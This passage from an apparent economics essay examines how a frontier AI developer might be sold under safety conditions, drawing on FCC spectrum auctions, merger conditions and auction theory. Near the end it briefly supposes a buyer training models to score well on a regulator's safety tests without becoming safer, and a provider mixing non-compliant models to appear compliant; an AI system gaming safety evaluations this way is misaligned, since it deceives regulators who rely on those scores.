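Suppose one carrier would pay up to $5 billion for the C block with the duty and $8 billion without it, while its nearest rival would pay $4 billion and $6 billion. The first carrier could buy the block with the duty at the reserve price and gain $360 million. But if it doesn't bid, nobody else will meet the reserve, and it can win the block without the duty for just over $6 billion and gain almost $2 billion. So it waits, and the duty is dropped even though the carrier would have paid the reserve price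 with the duty attached.

A bidder that wants the duty more than the licence can prevent this by bidding the reserve price. There will then be no second auction, so the carrier may as well compete for the restricted block. Google did roughly this. It bid for a package covering all 50 states, and by round 13 its bid had reached $4.29 billion. The next permitted bid was $4.87 billion. Google waited three rounds while the lack of other bids brought the minimum down, then offered $4.71 billion on 31 January 2008 and did not bid again.

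Four days later Verizon, which had been bidding for other blocks, moved into the C block. It lacked the eligibility to bid for every region at once. But a regional bid didn't use up eligibility while Google's package was still winning, so Verizon could bid for a few regions at a time. When the total of its bids passed Google's bid, they all became winning bids. Verizon beat Google by about $30 million and took every region except Alaska. Brusco and colleagues estimate that the auction cost Google about $13 million, mostly in interest it could have earned on its deposit.

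Google's lawyer Richard Whitt told the *New York Times* that "our primary goal was to trigger the openness conditions", according to Technology Liberation Front's *Back to spectrum giveaways* (2008). An auction insider quoted by The Register (2008) thought Google would probably also have been interested in winning at the price it had bid. Google had to be prepared to win, because nobody outbid it for four days.

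A charity that wanted a safety condition attached to the sale of an AI developer could copy Google, if it could raise enough money to bid the reserve price. So could a company that expected to profit from the condition, as Google did from open phones. To remove this kind of influence, Brusco and colleagues suggest that bidders compete for the unrestricted licence and that the winner then choose whether to accept the duty in return for a set discount. That might suit a duty that is merely useful, but it would work badly for a safety duty, because a careless buyer would find compliance expensive and turn the discount down.

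### What the open-access duty cost

The table covers the four largest blocks and gives prices for licences in the 50 states. It draws on Brusco and colleagues and on *Testimony of Coleman Bazelon* (2008), which the economist gave to a House subcommittee a month after the auction.

| Block | Reserve price | Coverage required by the end of the licence term | Special duty | Price per person per megahertz |
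|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.81 billion | 70% of the area | None | $1.17 |
| B | $1.38 billion | 70% of the area | None | $2.70 |
| C | $4.64 billion | 75% of the population | Open access | $0.77 |
| D | $1.33 billion | 99.3% of the population | Network shared with emergency services | Not sold |

The C block sold for 72% less than the B block on this measure. FCC commissioner Robert McDowell concluded that phone companies had put the highest value on spectrum without the open-access duty, according to RCR Wireless.

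Bazelon thought the duty explained only part of the gap. Verizon had already promised open access on its existing network, so it can't have expected the rule to cost much. The C-block licences also covered such large regions that few companies could bid for them, and the package rules made it hard for regional bidders to displace Google. Bazelon had argued against large licences before the auction, so he was defending an earlier position. But the A-block price supports his view, since the A block had no open-access duty and still sold for 57% less than the B block. He estimated that possible interference, mainly from high-powered transmitters allowed in the neighbouring E block and partly from nearby television stations, could explain a discount of up to 40%.

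Verizon's bidding gives another estimate. The company switched to the C block when the price there was about $1.10 per person per megahertz below the average for the A and B blocks. That gap comes to $6.8 billion over 22 megahertz and 281 million people. The figure reflects every difference Verizon saw between the blocks, so the duty alone presumably cost less, perhaps much less. Nobody could isolate the price of the duty even with several blocks on sale at once. It would be harder still in the sale of a single AI developer, because no similar company would be for sale without the duty.

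### How the FCC enforced open access, then waived part of it

Verizon started service on the C block in December 2010. Four months later it asked Google to hide eleven programs in its application store, and Google did so. The programs let customers connect a laptop through their phone without paying Verizon's monthly fee for such connections. The advocacy group Free Press says it complained to the FCC after news reports revealed the request (Free Press, 2012).

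The FCC opened an investigation of Verizon in October 2011 and settled it the following July. Verizon paid $1.25 million, according to the Benton Institute's *Verizon Wireless To Pay $1.25 Million To Settle Investigation*. Under the settlement, published as *Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless* (2012), Verizon's lawyers had to check any request the company made to an app store about the availability of particular apps. For two years, Verizon also had to train the relevant staff, file compliance reports and disclose any breach within 15 days of finding it.

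The payment was less than 0.03% of what Verizon had bid for the C block, so it is unlikely to have deterred the company. The reporting duties were probably more useful. The FCC had also acted on a complaint about a specific, visible breach, whereas it usually did less to enforce the promises broadcasters made in comparative hearings.

The ban on locking phones was less durable. In 2019 the FCC let Verizon lock a phone for its first 60 days, to deter people from obtaining phones by fraud and reselling them. When Verizon bought TracFone, a prepaid phone provider, in 2021, it agreed to cut TracFone's locking period from a year to 60 days. Verizon said fraud then rose by about 55%, and estimated that it lost 784,703 devices to fraud in 2023.

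In January 2026 the FCC waived the rule for Verizon, along with the TracFone commitment, until it sets an industry-wide policy. The order, *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026), instead holds Verizon to a voluntary industry code, under which companies unlock prepaid phones within a year and other phones once the customer has paid for them. The waiver covers only locking, so the duty to allow customers' chosen applications remains.

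Opponents, including the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objected that Verizon had bought the spectrum cheaply because of the duty and would now keep the discount without the duty. The FCC replied that the waiver gave Verizon no windfall because the company had borne the duty for 18 years, longer than the original licence term. This argument has some merit. If a duty costs the same every year forever and a bidder discounts future costs at 10% a year, the first 18 years account for more than four-fifths of the total cost the bidder would calculate. But Verizon still keeps the rest of the price discount, and the 2019 waiver had already lightened the duty.

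The effect on later bidders may matter more. A company that expects to get a duty waived can bid almost as much as if the duty didn't exist, and will outbid a company that plans to comply. In February 2026 Appalachian Wireless, a regional carrier, asked for a waiver of the same rule.

### A duty that nobody would buy

For years, American police and fire departments often couldn't talk to each other by radio, and the D block was supposed to solve this problem. The winning bidder would build a national network using its own 10 megahertz and adjoining spectrum reserved for public safety. It could sell ordinary phone and data service on both, but emergency users would take priority in a crisis.

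The chipmaker Qualcomm made the only bid for the block, $472 million in the opening round, according to RCR Wireless' *D-Block challenges in play despite auction's end*. Urgent Communications' *FCC restarts D Block debate* reported that most observers thought the bid was part of Qualcomm's wider auction strategy and not a serious offer to work with emergency services. Frontline, the most likely bidder, had dropped out before the auction began.

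Some people suspected that an adviser to the public-safety groups had scared bidders away by proposing that the winner make lease payments. The FCC's inspector general investigated and concluded that the payment was "only a drop in one of the many buckets" that worried bidders, as quoted in Washington Technology's *IG clears spectrum adviser of allegations* (2008). He mainly blamed uncertainty and the prospect of high network costs. The winner would have to negotiate most of the terms with the public-safety licensee after the auction, so bidders couldn't work out what they would owe.

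Bazelon argued that the plan would have struggled even with clear terms. A phone company might spend 10% to 20% of its revenue on access to spectrum, so a cheaper licence can pay for a duty only if the duty costs less than that. A network that reaches 99.3% of the population and gives emergency users priority when demand is highest would cost far more. He recommended that the FCC set no reserve price if it tried again. In September 2008 the FCC proposed a minimum of $750 million, according to *FCC revisits D block sell off plan* (2008), but it never sold the licence. In 2012 Congress gave the spectrum to a new public body, FirstNet, with about $7 billion to build the network that the government had hoped a buyer would build in return for a cheaper licence. FirstNet hired AT&T to build it.

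A seller can compensate a buyer for accepting a duty by lowering the price, but only down to zero. In the sale of a frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that discount could cover an expensive duty, provided buyers can estimate what the duty will cost. A condition requiring the buyer to agree a safety plan with an agency after the sale would have the same defect as the D block's, because bidders could not estimate its cost in advance.

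The FCC had a fallback for its other blocks but not for the D block. If the B block's demanding coverage rule had kept bids below the reserve, the FCC would have offered those licences again with an easier rule. It later cited the B block's success in response to a critic of the rule, as evidence that the rule was reasonable.

### DISH as the replacement for Sprint

Regulators can also impose conditions when they approve a merger. In 2018 T-Mobile agreed to buy Sprint, which would reduce the number of national mobile networks in the United States from four to three. The Justice Department allowed the merger in July 2019 on terms designed to create a new fourth competitor. Under these terms, DISH, a satellite television company, would pay $1.4 billion for Sprint's prepaid business, which included Boost Mobile and had about nine million customers. DISH could also use T-Mobile's network for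 seven years while it built its own.

DISH was a controversial choice because it had spent years buying spectrum and built very little with it. The FCC therefore obtained unusually exact promises. DISH would offer fifth-generation (5G) service to 20% of the population by 14 June 2022 and 70% by 14 June 2023, using at least 15,000 sites and providing download speeds of at least 35 megabits per second. If it fell short, it would owe the Treasury up to $2.2 billion and could lose licences.

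DISH met the first deadline. In September 2023 the FCC accepted that DISH had also met the national coverage and site targets due that June, though not yet the speed target. It met the speed target in March 2024, nine months late, after testing the network by driving around with measuring equipment. The FCC later postponed further deadlines for individual licence areas, in return for DISH covering 80% of the population by the end of 2024 and offering a cheap phone plan. By 2025 the network had about 24,000 sites.

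Customers didn't follow, and Boost had shrunk to about seven million subscribers. EchoStar, which had become DISH's parent company at the end of 2023, owed more than $20 billion. In May 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told EchoStar that the agency was examining whether it had met its obligations, and reopened the question of the postponed deadlines. SpaceX had been complaining to the FCC that EchoStar barely used a band that SpaceX wanted for satellite phone service. EchoStar withheld interest payments to its lenders and said the inquiry had stalled its plans for the network.

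EchoStar then agreed to sell much of its spectrum. In August 2025 AT&T agreed to buy licences for about $23 billion. In September SpaceX agreed to buy others for about $17 billion, half of it in SpaceX shares, and in November it agreed to buy a further $2.6 billion of licences for more shares. Carr ended the inquiry after the September deal. At the end of 2025 the sales still needed the FCC's approval. Boost remains a brand that relies mainly on AT&T's network, and EchoStar has been shutting down most of its own network.

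DISH kept nearly all of its measurable promises to the FCC, one of them late, but the country still went back to three national networks. The promises were about coverage because regulators can measure it. The Justice Department wanted competition, which also required customers, money and an owner that preferred running a network to selling its spectrum. EchoStar can reasonably argue that the inquiry pushed it to sell. But Boost had been losing customers for years before the inquiry, and an owner might well have sold anyway at the prices offered for the spectrum.

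The penalties had little effect on that choice. DISH could have owed at most $2.2 billion for missing its 2023 targets, while the licences it kept by building were part of a portfolio that sold for over $42 billion. This gave DISH a strong incentive to build enough to keep the licences, but not to stay in the business afterwards. The buyer of an AI developer could likewise keep a safety promise without achieving its purpose. If it promised to spend a fixed share of its computing capacity on safety research, an auditor could confirm the spending without learning whether the research had made any model safer.

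### What makes a condition enforceable

Compliance with a condition has to be measurable, as it is for "do not lock phones" and "cover 70% of the population" but not for a promise to compete vigorously. The measure also has to be close to what the regulator wants, as DISH's case shows. A regulator could easily check whether an AI developer had let named outside testers examine a model before releasing it. A duty to release only safe models is closer to the regulator's aim, but competent experts could disagree about whether the developer had complied.

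Someone also has to measure compliance. An advocacy group was able to police the C block without any special powers because anyone with a phone could see that an application had disappeared from a store. DISH's speeds had to be tested on the road using a method the FCC had agreed to. Outsiders can't see whether an AI developer skipped an internal test or ignored its result, so the monitor would need access to the company's records and probably to its unreleased models.

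The penalty, multiplied by the chance of punishment, has to exceed what the company gains from a breach. If skipping a test saves a developer $100 million and the regulator punishes one breach in four, a penalty below $400 million leaves the developer better off breaking the rule. A penalty can also be weak because it takes away something the company values little. In the 700 MHz auction, a winner that missed its coverage target could lose the areas it hadn't served. Bazelon pointed out that these would be the least valuable parts of the licence, so the threat would hardly change what a bidder was willing to pay. He also thought it could slow rural service, because anyone who bought an unserved area late in the term would have little time left to build there.

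Finally, the regulator has to be willing to use the penalty. The largest penalties are often the hardest to use. Cancelling a phone company's licence cuts off its customers, for example, and Sweden's regulator preferred to extend deadlines. Smaller penalties that rise with each month of delay are more credible. A regulator's willingness to act also depends on who is in charge. The FCC relaxed DISH's deadlines in September 2024, but eight months later, under a new chairman, it was questioning that decision, even though DISH's network had grown. Enforcement of the conditions that two attorneys general placed on OpenAI's restructuring will also depend on who holds those offices.

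### Concessions unrelated to the sale

A regulator that can refuse a sale can demand a wide range of conditions for approving it. Since 1952 the FCC has been unable to compare a seller's chosen buyer with other possible buyers, so conditions are its main way to get a better result from a sale it doesn't want to block. Ruane's 2008 report for Congress, *Merger Review Authority of the Federal Communications Commission*, explains that merging companies must show that their deal serves the public interest. If the FCC expects harm, it can negotiate "voluntary" conditions tailored to that harm. Past conditions have included price freezes, asset sales and rules about the citizenship of key employees.

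Furchtgott-Roth (2025), in *FCC's Review of Mergers*, is more critical of the negotiations. He was an FCC commissioner from 1997 to 2001 and believes the agency has no legal authority to review whole mergers. According to him, the FCC settles conditions in private and insists that companies "volunteer" them, which stops the companies from challenging them in court later. A company that refuses faces a hearing before an administrative law judge, which takes so long that companies usually abandon the deal first. The conditions can therefore have little to do with any harm from the merger, or go beyond what the FCC could require by an ordinary rule.

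Critics now most often cite the FCC's approval of Skydance's purchase of Paramount. Skydance, a film company, agreed in 2024 to merge with Paramount, which owned CBS, in a deal worth about $8 billion. The FCC had to approve the transfer of CBS's broadcast licences. While the FCC was considering the deal, Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which Donald Trump accused CBS of deceptively editing an interview with Kamala Harris. Three weeks later, in July 2025, the FCC approved the sale by two votes to one. Skydance had promised to have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, to ensure a range of political viewpoints in its programming, and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, said the FCC was using its power over the merger to control a newsroom.

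Carr defended the commitments, saying that Skydance had made them itself and that they served the public interest. He argued that Americans had lost trust in the national news media, and that broadcasters, who use public airwaves, owe the public fair coverage and attention to local needs. He also denied that the lawsuit had played any part in the approval.

The claim that the promises were voluntary is weak, for the reasons Furchtgott-Roth gives. Carr's point about the breadth of the FCC's mandate is stronger, since the "public interest" has long covered more than competition and the FCC considered programme plans in comparative hearings for decades. But the Communications Act also forbids the FCC to censor broadcasters. By extracting a promise during a merger, the agency can achieve something close to what it may not order directly. Hazlett thought officials had always wanted this kind of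 hidden influence from free licences.

An official who had to approve the sale of an AI developer could demand changes to how its models answer political questions and call that a safety commitment. It would help to require the regulator to publish the harm that each condition addresses, and to let the buyer complete the purchase and then challenge a condition in court. Furchtgott-Roth would go further and leave mergers to the antitrust agencies, which have to persuade a judge before they can block one. That would remove most of the opportunity for this kind of bargaining, but nobody would then review the sale for safety, because antitrust law is concerned with competition.

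## Auction theory when the wrong buyer harms others

Most auction theory assumes that a losing bidder doesn't care who wins. This assumption is reasonable for a painting but not for a frontier AI developer, whose new owner could take customers from the losing bidders or cause an accident that hurts people who never bid. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out what a seller should do when losing bidders care who wins.

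Their main example was Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Steven Miller estimated in *Foreign Affairs* that maintaining a working arsenal would cost more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but they feared that Ukraine would sell weapons or nuclear material to other countries, several of which were interested. Ukraine instead agreed to dismantle the weapons, and both powers rewarded it for doing so. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and $350 million for dismantling, and President Clinton added another $200 million. Russia was believed to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

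### When a seller earns more by not selling

In the model, πᵢ is what the asset is worth to buyer i, and αᵢⱼ is the harm that buyer j suffers if buyer i owns it. If the seller keeps the asset, no buyer gains or loses. The harm depends on both the owner and the victim, so a buyer may fear one rival much more than another.

In a simple example, two buyers each value the asset at 10, each would suffer harm of 30 if the other owned it, and everyone knows these figures. If the seller sells to buyer 1, that buyer will pay up to 40, which is 10 for the asset and 30 to keep it away from buyer 2. Buyer 2 will pay nothing, because it suffers the harm anyway. The seller therefore gets at most 40. But if the seller offers to keep the asset in return for a payment from both buyers, each will pay up to 30, so the seller can get 60.

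The general rule comes from the same comparison. The seller can start by charging every buyer for its worst fear, meaning the harm it would suffer if the rival it fears most got the asset. In return, the seller keeps the asset. If the seller sells to buyer i instead, it can charge that buyer an extra πᵢ. But every other buyer j now suffers αᵢⱼ and will pay that much less. Selling therefore changes the seller's revenue by

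πᵢ − (the sum of αᵢⱼ over all the other buyers j)

Selling therefore pays only if the buyer's value exceeds the total harm it would do to the other buyers. In the example, selling leaves the seller 20 worse off than keeping the asset (10 − 30 = −20). If the harm were only 6, the seller would get 16 by selling and 12 by keeping the asset, a gain of 4 from selling.

A seller following this rule cares only about revenue, yet it chooses the outcome that is best for the seller and buyers combined, because the buyers' payments make it account for the harm. But the buyers do badly. In the first example, each ends up 30 worse off than if the seller had had nothing to sell. Lecture slides by Kodritsch (2011), *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, describe the seller as exploiting the buyers' "worst fears".

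### The threat and its weaknesses

The buyers pay only because refusing would leave them no better off. If buyer 1 refuses, the seller sells the asset to buyer 2 for about 10, and buyer 1 suffers harm of 30. With more buyers, the seller threatens each one with a sale to the rival whose ownership would harm that buyer most.

If both buyers refused, the seller would keep the asset and neither would pay. But the seller sets the payments so that each buyer does slightly better by taking part, whatever the other does. The buyers could still defeat the scheme by making side payments to each other. Jehiel and colleagues thought the United States and Russia had probably cooperated to some extent. They found it harder to imagine the United States credibly paying countries in the Middle East not to buy.

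The seller also has to keep its promise not to sell, even though it would like to sell the asset after collecting 30 from each buyer. Ukraine could rule out a later sale by destroying its missiles. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) extends the theory to sellers who can destroy the asset or threaten to. The owner of an AI developer could delete its model weights, but it would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

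Resale becomes a problem if the seller can't commit itself. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) describes a model in which each owner can sell the asset on until a deadline. In its example, one firm values the asset at 6.5 and harms nobody. Another values it at 10.1 but causes 4 in harm to other firms, leaving a net benefit of 6.1. The first firm is the better owner, but the second ends up with the asset no matter who owns it at the start, because each seller can leave the harmed firms out of the deal.

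If every firm could veto a sale, the best owner would keep the asset. A regulator that reviews every transfer of an AI developer is a rough substitute for that veto, provided it sides with those the transfer would harm.

### What bids mean when bidders fear one another

In an ordinary auction, the seller makes no such threats and only the winner pays. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the price can then depend heavily on who each bidder thinks will win.

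In a simple example, three AI companies bid for a fourth, which is worth 10 to each of them. Companies 1 and 2 are close rivals, and each would suffer harm of 30 if the other won. Company 3 would suffer 20 if either of them won, but they would each suffer only 5 if Company 3 won. The sale is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

If companies 1 and 2 each expect the other to be the main threat, both bid 40 and one of them pays 40. If companies 1 and 3 instead expect to compete with each other, company 3 will bid up to 30 to stop company 1, but company 1 will bid only 15 to stop company 3, so company 3 wins and pays 15. Company 2 stays out because it doesn't much mind company 3 winning. The same asset can therefore sell for either 40 or 15 among the same bidders, so neither price reliably measures what it is worth.

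Bidders may also leave it to someone else to stop a harmful buyer. Suppose a newcomer values an asset at 10 and, by winning it, would do harm of 30 to each of two established companies that have no use for the asset. Either company would pay 10 to keep the newcomer out, but would rather the other paid. Each may therefore hold back, so the newcomer sometimes wins even though it does total harm of 60. A charity that wanted to keep an AI developer away from a careless buyer might also hold back if it thought a government would step in.

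### What an auction can't find out

So far the seller has known every value and every harm. In the second half of their paper, Jehiel and colleagues assume that only the buyer knows what the asset is worth to it and how much harm it would do to others.

A well-designed auction can get a buyer to reveal how much it values the item, because that affects what it is willing to pay. The harm a buyer would do to others doesn't affect what it is willing to pay, so if admitting to more harm lowered its chance of winning, every buyer would claim to be harmless. Jehiel and colleagues prove that, in any auction in which buyers answer honestly, a buyer's chance of winning can't depend on the harm it reports. The seller has to rely on an estimate of the average harm, or on some known connection between harm and value.

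In the paper's example, there are two buyers. Each buyer's value and the harm each would do are equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 1, so the average harm is 0.5. The seller maximises revenue by selling to the buyer with the higher value, but only if that value is above 0.75. If neither buyer would do harm, the minimum would be 0.5. Each buyer pays at least 0.375, even with no chance of winning, and the seller expects to collect about 1.11 in total.

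This policy allows some sales that leave the seller and buyers worse off in total, and blocks some that would leave them better off. A buyer with a value of 0.8 that would do harm of 0.95 can win, although the sale would create a total loss of 0.15. A buyer with a value of 0.7 that would do harm of 0.1 can't win, although selling to it would create a total gain of 0.6.

This may be the paper's most important result for AI. A seller can't learn from bids which buyer is dangerous, however it designs the auction, so it has to find out another way, such as by inspecting the buyers or checking their records, as merit reviewers try to do. The alternative is to wait and see what harm the owner does, then make it pay, which works only if the owner has enough money.

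### The public doesn't bid

Every victim in the model is a potential buyer that can pay the seller, unlike most of the people a careless AI developer might harm.

In a variation on the first example, each buyer still values the asset at 10 but would do harm of only 2 to the other buyer and 50 to the public. The seller compares 10 with 2 and sells, because selling brings in 12 and not selling brings in 4. When the harm to the public is included, the sale does net damage of 42. The seller takes account of the harm to the other buyer only because that buyer can pay to avoid it.

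*Audited Auctions* (2026), a paper about online advertising, makes the same point about auctions in general. Even if the rules encourage every bidder to bid honestly, selling to the highest bidder can do unlimited damage, because the bids don't reflect the harm to everyone else. Sometimes bidders even offer more because they can profit from harming the public. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that a monopoly is worth more than several competing firms combined, since a monopolist can overcharge its customers. A buyer that planned to dominate the AI market could therefore outbid one that expected competition.

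A government could bid on the public's behalf, much as the American and Russian governments paid Ukraine partly to protect their own citizens. But an owner that expected such a payment would have a reason to look for a frightening buyer, since a greater threat would bring a larger payment.

A government that runs the sale can add the effect on the public to its calculation. Jehiel and Moldovanu include a version of their rule in which the seller also counts gains and losses to consumers. In the example above, a government using this version would refuse to sell if it believed the harm to the public was greater than 8. A rough estimate would therefore be enough if the true harm was 50, but the government would need a precise one if it was close to 8.

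*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes giving people affected by an AI agent direct power to halt it after its release. The proposal builds on schemes in which individual contributions take effect only if together they reach a set total. According to the paper, a company may have no commercial reason to accept such a scheme, so a government would probably have to impose it.

### How a careless buyer outbids a careful one

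If courts could make the owner of an AI developer pay for all the harm the developer caused, buyers would account for that harm in their bids. Bankruptcy limits this effect.

In an extended version of the earlier example, an accident would cost other people $200 billion. The chance of one is 1% under the careful buyer and 10% under the careless buyer.

| Amounts in billions of dollars | Careful buyer | Careless buyer |
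|---|---|---|
| Earnings before safety costs | 100 | 100 |
| Safety spending | 15 | 5 |
| Expected cost of an accident to other people | 2 | 20 |
| Highest bid if the owner must pay the full cost | 83 | 75 |
| Highest bid if courts can recover at most 30 | 84.7 | 92 |

With full liability, the careful buyer wins. If courts can recover only $30 billion before the owner goes bankrupt, the careful buyer can expect to pay $0.3 billion in damages on average, and the careless buyer $3 billion. The careless buyer outbids the careful one by more than $7 billion, although its expected harm to other people is ten times greater.

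The careful buyer can win only if courts can recover more than about $111 billion. The seller could require buyers to carry that much insurance or set that amount aside. But few buyers could do either, so the requirement might exclude nearly everyone.

Customers can also reward a careful owner. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which companies build products on another company's model and bear some of the costs if that model proves unsafe. The provider can charge more for a safer model, and competition among these companies generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. In the example with limited liability, the careful buyer would win if its reputation brought in an extra $7.5 billion. But the paper does not analyse catastrophic risks, for which limited liability matters most.

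### Why the poorest bidder may bid the most

A buyer's wealth matters as well as its plans. In *High Bids and Broke Winners*, Zheng (2001) studied bidders that differ only in how much money they have. The asset turns out to be worth either a known amount or nothing. A bidder that offers more than it has must borrow the difference. Once it learns what the asset is worth, it can either pay its bid or go bankrupt and lose all its own money.

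Say the asset has an 80% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 20% chance of being worthless, which makes it worth $80 billion on average. Borrowing costs 10%. A bidder with $60 billion of its own can offer up to $82.7 billion without expecting to lose money. A bidder with only $10 billion can offer up to $89.5 billion, because it has much less to lose in bankruptcy.

At a borrowing cost of 40%, these limits become $77.9 billion and $72.5 billion, and the richer bidder can offer more. A bidder who puts in an extra dollar of its own money saves interest if the asset is valuable but loses the dollar if the asset is worthless. If r is the cost of borrowing and θ the chance that the asset is worthless, the poorer bidder can offer more whenever r is below θ/(1 − θ), which is 25% here.

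Zheng developed the model to explain the mobile licence auction in which NextWave and other winners bid high on cheap government credit and then went bankrupt. In the model, slightly cheaper credit can still increase competition and revenue as long as the interest rate stays above the threshold. In *The Default-Prone U.S. Toxic Asset Auction Plan* (2009), Zheng found a similar danger in the US Treasury's plan to lend to buyers of banks' bad assets. Moderately poor bidders could outbid rich ones, then default if the assets couldn't be salvaged.

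*Auctions with Limited Liability through Default or Resale* (Pagnozzi and Saral, 2018) combines theory with laboratory experiments. Protecting bidders from losses can raise bids and revenue, but it can also give the asset to the wrong bidder. In laboratory auctions of this kind, people bid more when defaulting is cheap, though not by as much as the theory predicts.

The auction's format also affects how often winners go bankrupt. In *Bidding into the Red*, Board (2007) found that second-price auctions led to higher prices and more bankruptcies than first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. In some of Board's numerical examples, switching to a second-price auction raised prices by 20% and the probability of bankruptcy by 5%.

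The seller's choice of auction format should depend on how much value survives a bankruptcy. When the British government took over Connex's rail franchise in south-east England, many of the assets and employees stayed in place and the service changed little. When the broadcaster ITV Digital went bankrupt, owing £178 million for football rights, it lost 7% of its customers a month and laid off hundreds of people. Board found that a seller should use a first-price auction if bankruptcy is very costly, but a second-price auction if the seller can resell the assets to the losing bidders.

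An AI developer would probably be more like ITV Digital, because its researchers could leave. This is an argument for sealed first-price bids. Open bidding helps bidders avoid the winner's curse, but the winner pays roughly what the second-highest bidder would have paid, as in a second-price auction. A seller would have to decide whether it was more worried about bidders' mistakes or about bidders who could afford to gamble.

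### Scoring price and safety together

A seller that cares about safety could make it part of the bid. In a scoring auction, each bidder offers a price and a level of quality, a formula announced in advance combines them into a score, and the best score wins. Governments use such auctions for purchases when they care about things like delivery time and design as well as price. The economist Yeon-Koo Che published the classic analysis in 1993.

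For the sale of an AI developer, the formula might be

score = price in billions of dollars + w × safety points

where w is the number of billions that the seller would give up for one more safety point. Let the careful buyer offer $85 billion and 90 safety points, and the careless buyer $95 billion and 40 points. The careful buyer gives up $10 billion in price for a lead of 50 points, so it wins if w is above 0.2.

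That assumes both buyers keep their promises. If the careful buyer might break its promise and provide only 40 points of safety, the seller should count the average number of points it expects from that buyer. The table assumes the careless buyer always provides the 40 points it promised.

| Weight (w) | Chance that the careful buyer keeps its promise | Careful buyer's score | Careless buyer's score | Winner |
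|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 94 | 99 | Careless |
| 0.3 | 100% | 112 | 107 | Careful |
| 0.3 | 80% | 109 | 107 | Careful |
| 0.3 | 50% | 104.5 | 107 | Careless |

The careful buyer's offer is better only if w times the chance that the buyer keeps its promise exceeds 0.2. If the weight w is 0.3, that chance must exceed two-thirds.

The weight also affects what bidders offer. In Che's analysis, a bidder improves quality until the next improvement would cost it more than the points are worth, then competes on price. Che also found that a government seeking the best deal should give quality less weight than it thinks quality deserves, to limit the profits of the most efficient suppliers. A regulator that cared about harm to the public rather than revenue would have no reason to underweight quality.

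Dishonest bidders are a more serious problem, because if nobody enforces the promises, the careless buyer can also promise 90 points. With a weight of 0.3, it scores 122 and beats the careful buyer's 112. A larger weight doesn't help, because both bidders get the same points and the careless one still has $10 billion more to spend. Sweden's 3G contest, which awarded points for promised coverage but none for price, rewarded exaggeration in a similar way. The expected penalty for breaking the promise has to be at least $10 billion to remove the advantage, and the buyer has to be able to pay the fine.

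Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, extended Che's theory to suppliers who differ in several ways, such as their fixed costs and the cost of improving quality. They showed that scoring auctions serve the government or company doing the buying better than either beauty contests or price-only auctions with a minimum quality standard. This counts against the obvious compromise of screening buyers and then selling to the highest bidder. Unlike a scoring auction, which rewards every improvement, that approach gives bidders no advantage for being safer than the screening requires.

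### A contest to build the most compliant model

A regulator can also hold a contest without selling anything. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for companies that want to release AI models.

1. The regulator announces a minimum compliance score and a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, then submits the model.
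3. The regulator tests the models and bars those that score below the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random. Both companies in a pair can release their models, but only the one with the higher score gets the bonus.

This is an all-pay auction, because a company bids by spending money on compliance and can't get it back if it loses. Comparative hearings were all-pay contests too, but most of that spending was wasted, whereas here even the losers' spending should produce better models.

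Without a bonus, a company spends only what it takes to meet the minimum, because it has no reason to do more. The bonus makes it spend more. Suppose each company is equally likely to value the bonus at any figure from zero to $500 million. A company that values it at $400 million will spend $160 million more than the minimum requires, which gives it an 80% chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. A company that values it at $100 million will spend only $10 million extra.

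Bornstein and colleagues calculated that, compared with a simple minimum standard, their contest increased spending on compliance by up to about 20% and the share of companies taking part by up to about 15%. The effect on participation almost disappeared when the minimum was very cheap or very expensive to meet. These figures come from formulas and assumed distributions of what companies would gain, and the study involved no AI developers.

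The analysis explicitly assumes that companies and the regulator test models on the same kind of data, so that a company can predict its official score, and that a higher score always costs more. To support the second assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify people's gender and measured how far error rates differed between racial groups. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, the measure of unfairness fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Collecting more data costs money, so this result supports the assumption for one kind of fairness in one kind of model. It provides little evidence about whether spending more makes a frontier model less likely to cause a serious accident.

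The model also reduces compliance to a single number and assumes that no company values the bonus more than the right to release its AI system. If the bonus is small compared with what a frontier developer earns, it will have little effect. A contest would work poorly with only two or three developers, which could quietly agree to do no more than the minimum.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proposes a different design, in which the regulator charges AI providers a fee to enter the market and offers them licences that pay out according to how their models perform. The regulator sets the payouts so that a provider with a non-compliant model can't expect to recover its fee and therefore stays out. But a provider could switch at random between two non-compliant models to make their combined results appear to meet the standard, so the regulator has to define non-compliance broadly enough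 to include such mixtures.

It also matters which companies the rules cover. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer of a general AI system and the specialist companies that adapt it. When they applied safety rules only to the specialists, safety fell below its unregulated level in two of the three fields they considered. Rules for both kinds of company avoided this. A government that put safety conditions on an AI company's customers but not on its new owner could therefore reduce safety.

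### Safety has to be measurable

Both scoring auctions and compliance contests need a safety score the regulator can trust, and there is no agreed way to produce one for frontier developers yet. Bornstein and colleagues respond that several organisations already grade AI companies and models. But grades that are useful as information may not stay accurate once tens of billions of dollars depend on them.

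The scoring example shows how much accurate scoring matters. Suppose the careless buyer spends $1 billion training its models to do well on the regulator's tests, which raises its score from 40 to 80 points without making the models any safer. It then offers $94 billion and 80 points, against the careful buyer's $85 billion and 90 points. The careful buyer wins only if w is above 0.9, compared with 0.2 before. With w at 1, it wins by 175 to 174, and a measurement error of two points in the careless buyer's favour would reverse the result.

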